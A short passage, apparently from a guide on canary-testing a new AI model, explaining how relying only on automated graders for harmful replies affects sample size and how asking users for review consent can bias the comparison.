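Automated graders can count harmful replies without any employee reading them, which protects privacy but means that no person checks for false flags. In the earlier example, where the rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, a company that forbade human checks would have to send about eight times as much traffic to the new model to get the same result. It could instead ask users for permission to review flagged replies, but it would have to ask both groups in the same way before the canary starts. If it asked only after a harmful reply, the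 people most upset by the new model might refuse more often, and the comparison would miss their cases.
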